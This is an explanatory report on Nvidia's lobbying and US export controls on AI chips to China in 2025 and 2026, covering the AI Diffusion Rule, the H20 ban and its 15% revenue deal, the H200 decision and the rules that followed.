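# Nvidia's lobbying and the loosening of US limits on AI chip sales to China, 2025 to 2026

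## The chip limits Nvidia faced, and the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025

Nvidia designs most of the processors that companies use to train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2022 the US government has limited which of those chips Nvidia may sell to China. The second Trump administration began to loosen the limits in 2025. It withdrew a worldwide rule on AI chips in May, banned and then allowed sales to China of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip, and in December agreed to let China buy the much stronger H200. Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for looser limits throughout. Critics call the result regulatory capture, meaning that an industry steered public policy away from the public interest and towards its own.

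### How the controls work

An export control requires a seller to get the government's permission, called an export licence, before sending a given product to a given country or buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, decides on licences for AI chips, though other departments, including Defense and State, also review applications. A presumption of denial means that BIS refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it, while case-by-case review means that it judges each application on its merits.

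In 2018 Congress gave the president the power to control exports and told him to use it mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Commerce keeps the list of controlled products and investigates violations. An administration can change the chip limits quickly because Commerce's rules do not need a vote in Congress. The controls also apply to resales, so a dealer in Singapore needs a US licence to resell a controlled Nvidia processor to a buyer in Shanghai.

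Washington began limiting China's access to AI chips in autumn 2022, for more than one purpose. In guidance summarised by the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS has pointed to China's use of such chips in autonomous military systems, military intelligence, and the design and testing of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a wider aim of limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power behind the most advanced models, for civilian as well as military use. Much of the later argument depends on which aim one has in mind, because selling chips to a Chinese shopping platform may do little harm to the military aim but a good deal to the wider one.

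The first rule, issued in October 2022, restricted a chip only if it passed both a threshold for computing power and one for the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and later the H800, which matched the computing power of its best products but had slower links. BIS restricted such chips a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The National Law Review reported that the new rule dropped the link-speed condition. The rule kept the old threshold for computing power and added one for performance density.

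Both thresholds rest on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip can handle more short numbers than long ones in a second, and the multiplication puts the two on one scale. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have got round a limit on each chip by wiring together many small ones. For chips meant for data centres, the 2023 lines ran as follows:

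- A chip needed a licence for China, with a presumption of denial, if its TPP was 4,800 or more, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.
- A lower band started at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. A company could ship these chips to China only after notifying BIS, which could then demand a licence.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. According to widely circulated specifications, it performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16), just below the 2,400 threshold. Nvidia's chips of that generation measured about 814 square millimetres. At that size, the H20's performance density is about 2.9, also below the 3.2 threshold. The H100, the full-strength chip of the same generation, has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the H20 had about 15% of its power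 by the government's measure.

The 2023 thresholds set no limit on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from its own memory. The H20's bandwidth was about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again and again, and it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. The H20 was therefore good for running large models, even though it was poor for training them. It could be sold without a licence until the government banned it in April 2025.

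Nvidia had a lot of money at stake in China. The country, including Hong Kong, brought in about 26% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2022, the last one before the limits. The share fell to 17% two years later (Fortune, 2025) and to about 13% in the year to January 2025. But Nvidia as a whole was growing so fast that its yearly sales to China rose over the same period, from about $7 billion to about $17 billion. Without the controls, those sales might have grown even more.

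### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 15, 2025, five days before Joe Biden left office, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It mainly addressed countries that the controls of 2022 and 2023 had not. Those controls already covered China, Russia, several Gulf states and some other countries, as well as any company with its headquarters or parent in China, wherever it operated. The new rule required a licence by default to send an advanced AI chip to any country, and sorted countries into three tiers by how easily they could avoid that requirement.

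Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could keep buying chips more or less freely. The law firm Steptoe counted 25 embargoed destinations, to which exports stayed effectively prohibited. Everyone else fell into a middle tier of about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. That tier included some countries that think of themselves as close American partners, such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel (Goldman, 2025, *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips*).

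The rule capped computing power for each middle-tier country at 790 million TPP in total from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could negotiate a higher cap with Washington. An exception for small orders let a buyer take up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, outside the cap. Other exceptions covered companies with headquarters in allied countries and chips on their way through the manufacturing chain. Operators of large data centres could also apply for advance approval as "validated end users" if they met security conditions. Big American cloud companies that used this route had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% of it in any one middle-tier country.

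The rule also imposed the first US export control on model weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. The control applied only to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, and only to those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

*What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that BIS wanted to keep the inputs for advanced AI from adversaries and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The first aim applied to China, which could get access to restricted chips in two ways. One was diversion, the movement of legally sold chips to a buyer or country that may not have them. Goldman points to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of July 2024, which described an underground network that brought Nvidia chips into China, in part through sellers in Singapore.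 The other was rental. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could pay to use one in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, without bringing the chip into China. A cap on each country's chip imports would have limited both.

### Who objected

On the day BIS released the rule, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review" in a statement on the company's website. He argued that it would control technology already common in gaming PCs, weaken American competitiveness, and "do nothing to enhance U.S. security". He also praised the first Trump administration and looked forward to "a return" to its kind of policy. Until then, as Goldman notes, Nvidia had usually left such arguments to its trade associations.

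The complaint about gaming hardware had some substance, since Nvidia's best consumer graphics card of the time, the RTX 4090, exceeded the 4,800 threshold. The claim about security is much harder to defend. The press had already reported smuggling through third countries, and in November 2026 the Trump administration's own BIS named Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries as diversion risks. Nvidia could more fairly have argued that the rule burdened about 120 countries to deal with a problem in a few of them.

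Nvidia was one of many opponents of the AI Diffusion Rule. Microsoft and Oracle, which build data centres around the world and faced the geographic limits directly, had lobbied against it, Fortune reported, and the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association said it would hurt American chipmakers. Lisa Su, head of Nvidia's competitor AMD, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that her company was "happy" to see the rule go. At the same hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he preferred "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", but added that some guardrails should remain, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*. The European Commission objected that the rule treated some EU members worse than others, Poland protested against its place in the middle tier, and China's commerce ministry condemned the whole rule. Steptoe records that some AI companies publicly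 supported it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was one of them.

The rule's withdrawal does not clearly support the charge of regulatory capture. Nvidia had asked for it, but so had several of the world's largest companies and a number of allied governments, and pressure from any of them might have been enough. The new administration also had its own reasons to drop a Biden rule. It could offer access to chips country by country in trade talks, a possibility that Goldman had raised in January and several law firms raised again in May.

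### The withdrawal

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it. BIS promised a formal notice and, later, a replacement rule. Nvidia had welcomed the "new direction on AI policy" the week before.

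BIS's stated grounds for withdrawing the rule are close to Nvidia's in substance, but almost any opponent of the rule would have given the same ones. In its statement, BIS did not answer the drafters' argument about diversion. Instead, it issued three pieces of guidance the same day.

The first concerned Chinese chips. BIS said that advanced processors from Chinese designers had probably been designed or produced in breach of US export law, because they relied on American software or on equipment made with American technology. US law forbids anyone to buy, sell, use or service a controlled item while knowing of such a breach. BIS said it would presume that this ban applied to three processors from the Chinese company Huawei, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. A user can answer that presumption by showing that the right licences exist, and companies that take a chip apart only to study it are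 exempt. The text is therefore a little narrower than Nextgov's report that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would now violate US controls. Huawei is Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, so a warning to Huawei's customers in third countries presumably did not hurt Nvidia.

The second piece dealt with renting out computing power to train AI models for Chinese companies. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis, in *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework*, explains that a supplier could need a licence if it had "knowledge" that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Knowledge legally includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier could not avoid the requirement by ignoring warning signs. Even so, the warning largely did not cover a Chinese internet company that rented Nvidia chips abroad to train a commercial chatbot.

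The third gave exporters eleven warning signs of diversion and seven suggested checks on customers. The signs included a buyer that had never ordered advanced chips before October 2022, a residential delivery address, and a company with almost no online presence.

Steptoe read the package as a change of strategy, not a broad retreat from controls on AI chips. That seems right for direct sales to China, because the earlier rules stayed in force with their presumption of denial, and the withdrawal did not make any more Nvidia chips legal to ship to Chinese buyers. But the reading is too generous for indirect routes. The caps would have limited how many chips reached the countries from which smugglers and rental companies could supply China, regardless of what exporters knew or suspected. The guidance relied on exporters to notice problems and turn down business. BIS did not put a general licence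 requirement on large-scale computing for Chinese companies in foreign data centres until November 2026.

### Eighteen months on the books

BIS was slow to issue the promised notice. On February 26, 2026, it sent a final rule to rescind parts of the framework to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew the draft in March without explanation, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News. The AI Diffusion Rule therefore stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, though nobody enforced it.

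Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had asked the GAO in November 2025 whether Commerce could set the AI Diffusion Rule aside by press release. Commerce replied that it had only described how it meant to use its discretion. The GAO disagreed in its decision of May 12, 2026. It accepted that the planned rescission was not yet final, since Commerce had taken none of the required steps. But it found that the order not to enforce the rule was final, applied to every company, and suspended duties the rule had created. The order was therefore itself a rule. Commerce should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect, and Congress could then have voted to overturn it. Nvidia had complained in January 2025 that officials drafted the AI Diffusion Rule without proper legislative review, and by the GAO's reasoning they also suspended it without proper legislative review.

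The decision did not revive the rule, but it left exporters that relied on the press release with some risk, at least in theory. The law firm Pillsbury advised clients that the rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to pursue a violation.

BIS finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also set new limits on data centres abroad. BIS said in the document that the rule "has never been enforced". The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights and most of the special exceptions. BIS kept the exception for chips in the manufacturing chain and a provision that extends US jurisdiction to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, regardless of destination.

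## The H20 ban, its reversal and the 15% payment, April to August 2025

The Trump administration banned the H20, the strongest AI chip that Nvidia could still sell to China, a month before it withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. In July it promised to lift the ban, and in August it asked for a share of the revenue.

### From the dinner to the ban

Pressure for a ban had grown since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose chips included H20s, released a chatbot that came close to the best American ones. In February Senator Warren and a Republican colleague, Josh Hawley, asked the administration to restrict the H20. Chinese companies expected a ban and stocked up on H20s.

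On Friday, April 4, Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, where a seat cost $1 million. The following Wednesday, Feng and Allyn (2025) reported in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* that after the dinner the White House had shelved curbs on the H20 that were ready to take effect that week. Their account rests on two unnamed people, one of whom said the change came after Nvidia promised new investment in American data centres. It was unclear whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner. A third unnamed person said the curbs had been delayed earlier because BIS had lost too many staff.

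Any reprieve was very short. On April 9, the day the story appeared, the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. On April 14 it added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity. Nvidia announced the same day that it and its partners would produce up to $500 billion worth of AI equipment in the United States over four years. If Huang hoped the dinner or the investment would keep the H20 free of restrictions, neither did so in April.

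The government imposed the requirement by notifying Nvidia directly, without first publishing a rule. According to Nvidia's filing, which TipRanks quotes, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. That closed the gap in the 2023 thresholds, which did not cover memory. The requirement applied to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies with a parent in any of them. AMD faced the same restriction on its MI308.

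The government told Nvidia that H20 chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Rules already restricted the supply of chips for very large computing clusters in China, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the Chinese internet company Tencent had "very likely" broken them by installing H20s in a facility for training a large model. It also suspected DeepSeek. These were the institute's inferences, and BIS had made no such finding in public.

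Nvidia first expected the ban to cost it $5.5 billion in stock and parts it could no longer use. In May it put the actual charge at $4.5 billion and reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the ban took hold. The Information had reported that Chinese companies bought $16 billion worth in the first three months of the year. Both sales figures can be right only if Nvidia never delivered most of those orders.

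### The promise of licences in July

Huang kept lobbying, meeting Trump in the Oval Office and cultivating senior White House officials, according to a *New York Times* account summarised in the newsletter article *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China*. He told Trump that the H20 was far weaker than Nvidia's best chips and that the ban helped Nvidia's Chinese competitors. They met again on July 10. Four days later, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that it would receive licences. AMD received the same assurance.

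Officials gave several reasons for the reversal. The White House said it had relaxed the limits partly because China had eased its own restrictions on rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that H20 sales would deny Huawei a huge home market from which it could expand abroad.

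Lutnick and Sacks were largely repeating Huang's case. The magnets were a separate reason, because a government might trade chips for magnets even if it rejected all of Huang's arguments. Nobody outside the White House can say with much confidence which reason mattered most to Trump, but Huang's lobbying probably made the H20 easier to concede.

Twenty former officials and policy experts, among them Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick in late July to oppose the decision. They argued that the H20 was far from outdated for running models, and that China's armed forces would benefit. Huang had said in a CNN interview that month that the Chinese military would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. His claim is plausible for weapons that must work in a war, but less so for research. Reuters found in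 2024 that Chinese military institutes were buying small numbers of restricted Nvidia chips.

### Huang's case for selling, and the replies

Huang has argued much the same since the ban. According to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he complained on a 2025 earnings call that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", and said that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". He accepted in remarks to House members on December 1, 2026, that national security requires some limits on sales, but wanted American companies to compete within them.

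Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) gave the Senate Banking Committee his guiding principles: the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and the United States should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. He can therefore accept a ban on Nvidia's newest chips and still argue for selling older ones.

The best-known opponent in the industry is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that powerful AI would soon require millions of chips and that controls could decide whether China had them. He thought the government should already have banned some of the chips DeepSeek was using legally.

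**China will build its own chips if it cannot buy them.** Huang said in May 2025 that US policy assumed China could not make AI chips, and that this was clearly wrong. He is right that China can make them, but how many it can make is disputed. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, told Feng and Allyn that the H20 was better than many or most Chinese chips and that China could not make as many chips as it needed. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year.

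Nvidia had sold more chips than that to China in a single quarter. Press reports put the price of an H20 at $12,000 to $15,000, so sales of $4.6 billion imply roughly 300,000 to 380,000 chips. Comparing chip counts somewhat overstates Nvidia's advantage, because Huawei's best Ascend chip of the time had about five times the H20's computing power. But the Ascend had less memory bandwidth, which often matters more for running a model.

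Chinese developers have also described the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in December 2025 that their newest model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because they had trained it with less computing power. Huang's supporters can argue that scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient, and it probably did, but an efficient laboratory can still do more with more chips.

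China's shortage of chips may not last. Its chip factories depend on foreign machines, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead. If many machines reached China despite those controls, a ban on finished chips would delay the country much less.

**Sales keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software.** Most AI developers write programs that rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips. To switch to Huawei's chips, they have to rewrite and test their code, and much of Huawei's software is less mature. Huang says about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they had to use Huawei's system, they would improve it, and developers in other countries might then adopt it.

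This is probably Huang's best argument, since such habits last. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips after repeated technical failures. The episode supports Huang's view that developers prefer Nvidia. It also suggests that losing access to Nvidia chips would have slowed DeepSeek down, and that Beijing was pushing its companies towards Huawei anyway.

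Nvidia clearly benefits from Chinese developers' dependence on CUDA, its software platform. In November 2025 it warned investors that demand for its products could fall if developers ran open models on competitors' systems. The benefit to the United States is less clear. The dependence is useful to the country mainly if Washington can threaten to cut off access to CUDA, and each such threat gives China another reason to switch to alternatives.

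The argument that lost revenue weakens American research is sound in general but weak for Nvidia in these years. Huang said in May 2025 that sales to China would bring taxes and jobs to the United States, and the chip industry often adds that foreign sales pay for the next generation of products. But in the nine months to October 2025, which include the ban and the $4.5 billion charge, Nvidia raised its research spending by 41%, to $13.0 billion, and spent $36.7 billion buying back its own shares. It had enough spare cash to fund its research without Chinese customers. The argument was stronger for AMD, which earned 24% of its revenue in China in 2024.

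Sacks argued as often as Huang did that a ban gives Huawei a protected market. In their view, every chip Nvidia sells in China is one that Huawei does not sell, so Huawei loses both the money and the customers' help in fixing its chips' faults.

That argument holds only if Huawei has chips to spare. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, each H20 sold adds to China's computing power and takes few sales from Huawei. This was the situation in 2025, according to Kessler's figures. A ban would still have helped Huawei a bit, because desperate customers pay more and put up with worse software. Once Huawei can make more chips than its customers want, Nvidia's sales will start to displace Huawei's, and the argument will be much stronger.

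Beijing can also protect Huawei without Washington's help. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its *Made in China 2025* plan a year later, well before the first US limits on AI chips. In May 2024, when Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence, Beijing put about $47 billion into a third phase of the fund. When Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. The supply of American chips seems to have little influence on how hard China tries to replace them.

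The controls can therefore do little about China's ambition, but they can affect how much computing power it has in the meantime. Whether that matters depends on how much will be decided in the next few years. Amodei and Huang disagree about this, and many of their other disagreements follow from it. Amodei expects very powerful AI soon, so a delay of even a year or two matters a lot to him. Huang talks about AI more as an industry in which countries will compete for decades, and in which a lost market is hard to win back.

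Both men have money at stake. Huang wants access to a market he values at $50 billion. At the Senate hearing, Warren accused him of lying to justify the sales and of risking national security for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, some of which give their models away, and would benefit if they had fewer chips. It also buys computing power that runs on Nvidia chips, so it has reason to want more of them kept in the US. But Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Amodei kept criticising chip sales to China afterwards. Sacks kept his position at Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm with investments in AI companies, while he advised Trump.

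### The 15% arrangement

The promised licences had not arrived by early August, and Huang went back to the White House. On August 10 the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed people, that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China in return for licences. Trump confirmed the deal the next day, saying he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated it down to 15%.

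The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court has read this strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) it struck down a harbour charge on exported goods, which the government had called a fee for using ports. The court treated the charge as a tax because exporters paid in proportion to the value of their cargo, regardless of how much they used the harbour. A payment of 15% of revenue also rises with the value of the goods and is unrelated to BIS's cost of reviewing an application.

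The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for the chip controls, also forbids the government to charge any fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application.

The administration defended the arrangement mainly as good business. Trump called the H20 obsolete and said the United States should get something for letting Nvidia sell it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that other industries might follow the same model. After Trump had announced the terms, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics.

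Lawyers could make a better defence by pointing out that the H20 is made in Taiwan. If Nvidia ships it from there to China, it is arguably not an article "exported from any State", and the constitutional ban on export taxes may not apply. They could also argue that the payment is not a tax, because taxes are compulsory and Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay. That is not very persuasive, since the companies could not have sold the chips without a licence and Trump described the money as his price for approval.

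The fee ban in the 2018 law is harder to avoid, because it does not depend on where the chip comes from. The government could argue that a share of later sales is not a fee for considering an application, but the payment is obviously connected to the application if a company must promise it to get a licence. The arrangement looks unlawful under the statute, though whether it violates the Constitution is less certain. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest grounds to sue, but they wanted the licences.

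The payment also raised a policy objection. It did not reduce any danger the H20 had posed to national security in April, and if the chip was harmless, there was no reason to require a licence. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, warned that the arrangement would give the government an incentive to approve sales that strengthened China's AI.

At 15%, Nvidia would owe the government $150 million on every $1 billion of licensed H20 sales. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts in late August that the company might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of the chips in the following quarter, which would have brought the government $300 million to $750 million.

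Nvidia sold very little under the licences. In an August 2025 filing quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia said the government had granted some licences but the company had not yet shipped any H20s under them. In November it reported about $50 million in revenue from those licences, of which the government's 15% would be $7.5 million. By February 2026 Nvidia put the total at about $60 million, of which the government's share would be $9 million.

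Nvidia's accounts of the H20 licences in these filings mention no payment. The company wrote in August 2025 that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15%, and in November that they expected "15% or more", but both times it added that the government had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia also warned investors in the August filing that a request for a share of its revenue might expose it to litigation. Nvidia could have paid without mentioning it, because $9 million is too small for a company of its size to have to report separately, but there is no public sign that the Treasury received any money. When Nvidia described its newer H200 licences in August 2026, the charge it discussed was a 25% import tariff.

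## The H200 decision of December 2025 and what came of it

Chinese companies bought very few H20s after Washington allowed the sales again, and by December 2025 Huang was arguing to sell China better chips. On December 3 he discussed export controls with Trump, then met privately with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. He told reporters that "we can't degrade the chips that we sell to China", because buyers there would not accept them (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). John Kennedy, a Republican on the committee, skipped the meeting and said he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on the question. Warren complained that Huang was lobbying in secret and called for him to testify in public.

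### The GAIN AI Act and Trump's announcement

Huang also wanted the senators to drop a provision that would have made sales to China harder, according to Combs in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang courts Washington amid China chip export debate*. Supporters of the provision, the GAIN AI Act, hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* lists four things a company would have had to confirm before getting a licence to ship advanced chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo: that American customers did not want the chips, that no American orders were waiting, that the export would not delay deliveries in the United States, and that it would not harm American companies operating abroad.

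Nvidia replied that it was not depriving American customers of anything, so the act would only hurt competition in other markets. Microsoft and Amazon, two of its largest customers, supported the act, which would have given them priority over Chinese buyers.

Lawmakers left the act out of the defence bill that week. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg report, calls this a major win for Nvidia. But the White House had also lobbied against the act, so Huang's visit was probably not the only reason for the omission. Opponents of chip sales turned to another bill, the SAFE Act, which would have written the existing limits into law to stop BIS from loosening them on its own.

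On December 8 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25%. He excluded Blackwell, Nvidia's current generation of chips, and Rubin, the next one. He had earlier seemed open to selling China a weakened Blackwell chip, which senior members of his cabinet opposed. According to *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), a Reuters report carried by ARY News, officials saw the H200 as a compromise between selling Blackwell chips and selling nothing, which they thought would help Huawei. Eric Hirschhorn, a senior Commerce official under Barack Obama, called the decision "a terrible mistake to trade off national security for advantages in trade".

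### How much stronger the H200 is

The H200 looks like a moderate choice next to Blackwell, but much less so next to the chips Nvidia could sell to China the day before the decision. The figures below are approximate and come from published specifications. The figures for Huawei's chip are from a Reuters explainer, *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
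|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8.0 |

The H200 has about 6.7 times the H20's TPP, the government's measure of computing power, but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. The decision therefore mattered more for training models than for running them. The H200's TPP is also more than three times the 4,800 threshold above which BIS had presumed denial of export licenses since 2023.

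The H200 has about a third more computing power and about 50% more bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. That is a useful but not enormous lead, and Chinese buyers probably cared at least as much about Nvidia's software and how many chips they could get.

The B200 has about 2.3 times the H200's TPP, though TPP is only a rough guide to actual speed. The Institute for Progress estimated that Blackwell was about 1.5 times faster than the H200 at training and five times faster at running models, ARY News reported.

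How much China gains also depends on how many chips it buys. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the key question was whether the United States sold China a few hundred thousand chips of this class or several million. Training a large model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developers need many more to test new methods and serve customers.

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), published by the Institute for Progress the day before Trump's announcement, estimates how much AI computing power the United States and China would each get from chips made in 2026. If China received no American chips, legally or by smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much as China. The range depends on whether one counts Blackwell's speed with 8-bit numbers or with 4-bit numbers, which it handles faster. With unlimited H200 exports,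 the American advantage would fall to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. The lowest figure also assumes very high Chinese demand, so it is a worst case and not a forecast of the effect of the administration's policy.

### The rule of January 15, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into law with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips sold to buyers in China or Macau, if the chips have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X falls just under the first limit, so BIS probably chose that limit with the chip in mind.

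Case-by-case review applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip for China that just fits under the ceilings, as it did with the H20. The change also does not help Chinese companies that want chips for data centres abroad. A company headquartered in China can apply for H200s in Shanghai with some hope of approval, but BIS will presume denial if it wants them in Malaysia.

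A volume cap limits exports of a chip to China to 50% of what the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS counts the American shipments from the chip's launch to the date of the licence application, and measures both exports and American shipments in total TPP. For a single model, this is the same as counting chips.

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, puts the cap at 890,000 chips, which implies that American customers had received about 1.8 million. IAPS estimated that exports at the cap would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated the same percentage increase from one million H200s. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) expected almost 900,000 chips to be more than twice Chinese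 factories' output that year.

These estimates are consistent with each other. If 890,000 to one million H200s add 250%, the baseline is equivalent to about 360,000 to 400,000 H200s. But the three think tanks may well have relied on similar figures for Chinese production, so their agreement is not strong confirmation. The estimates also assume that China buys the full amount and that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers do not cut production in response. The percentage gain is smaller if China already gets many chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad.

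**American supply.** The exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. This is close to what the GAIN AI Act would have required, which Nvidia and the White House had opposed six weeks earlier. The main difference is that BIS can waive or rewrite its own rule, while only Congress can change a statute.

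The certification became harder to reconcile with Nvidia's business as the year went on. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress told investors that customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling in the next financial year. Nvidia expected only about 70% growth because it could not get enough supply. It could still reasonably argue that selling H200s it had already made would not delay orders for newer chips. That argument is much weaker for new production, since H200s also use scarce memory.

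The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, describe the buyer's physical security, and explain how the buyer checks its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, BIS also asks for a list of remote users from China, Russia and six other countries. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from each shipment on US soil to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

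BIS can check some of these conditions fairly easily. Nvidia's records show how many chips it has shipped, and a laboratory can measure a chip's speed. It is much harder to find out who logs in to a data centre in China, or what they do with a model after training it. CNAS called the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable", which seems right for the rules on users but too harsh for the volume cap and the tests.

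### A tariff in place of an export charge

The 25% that Trump announced became an import tariff. The rule allows case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States, and BIS still presumes denial for shipments to China from anywhere else. Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia has to bring each chip into the United States, where the government collects the tariff, before sending it to China.

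Trump imposed the tariff on January 14, 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* explains that the tariff covers chips in two narrow bands of TPP and memory bandwidth. The H200 falls in one and the MI325X in the other. These chips are exempt if they are for American data centres, research, start-ups, public agencies or most other domestic uses, so in practice the tariff applies almost entirely to chips bound for China.

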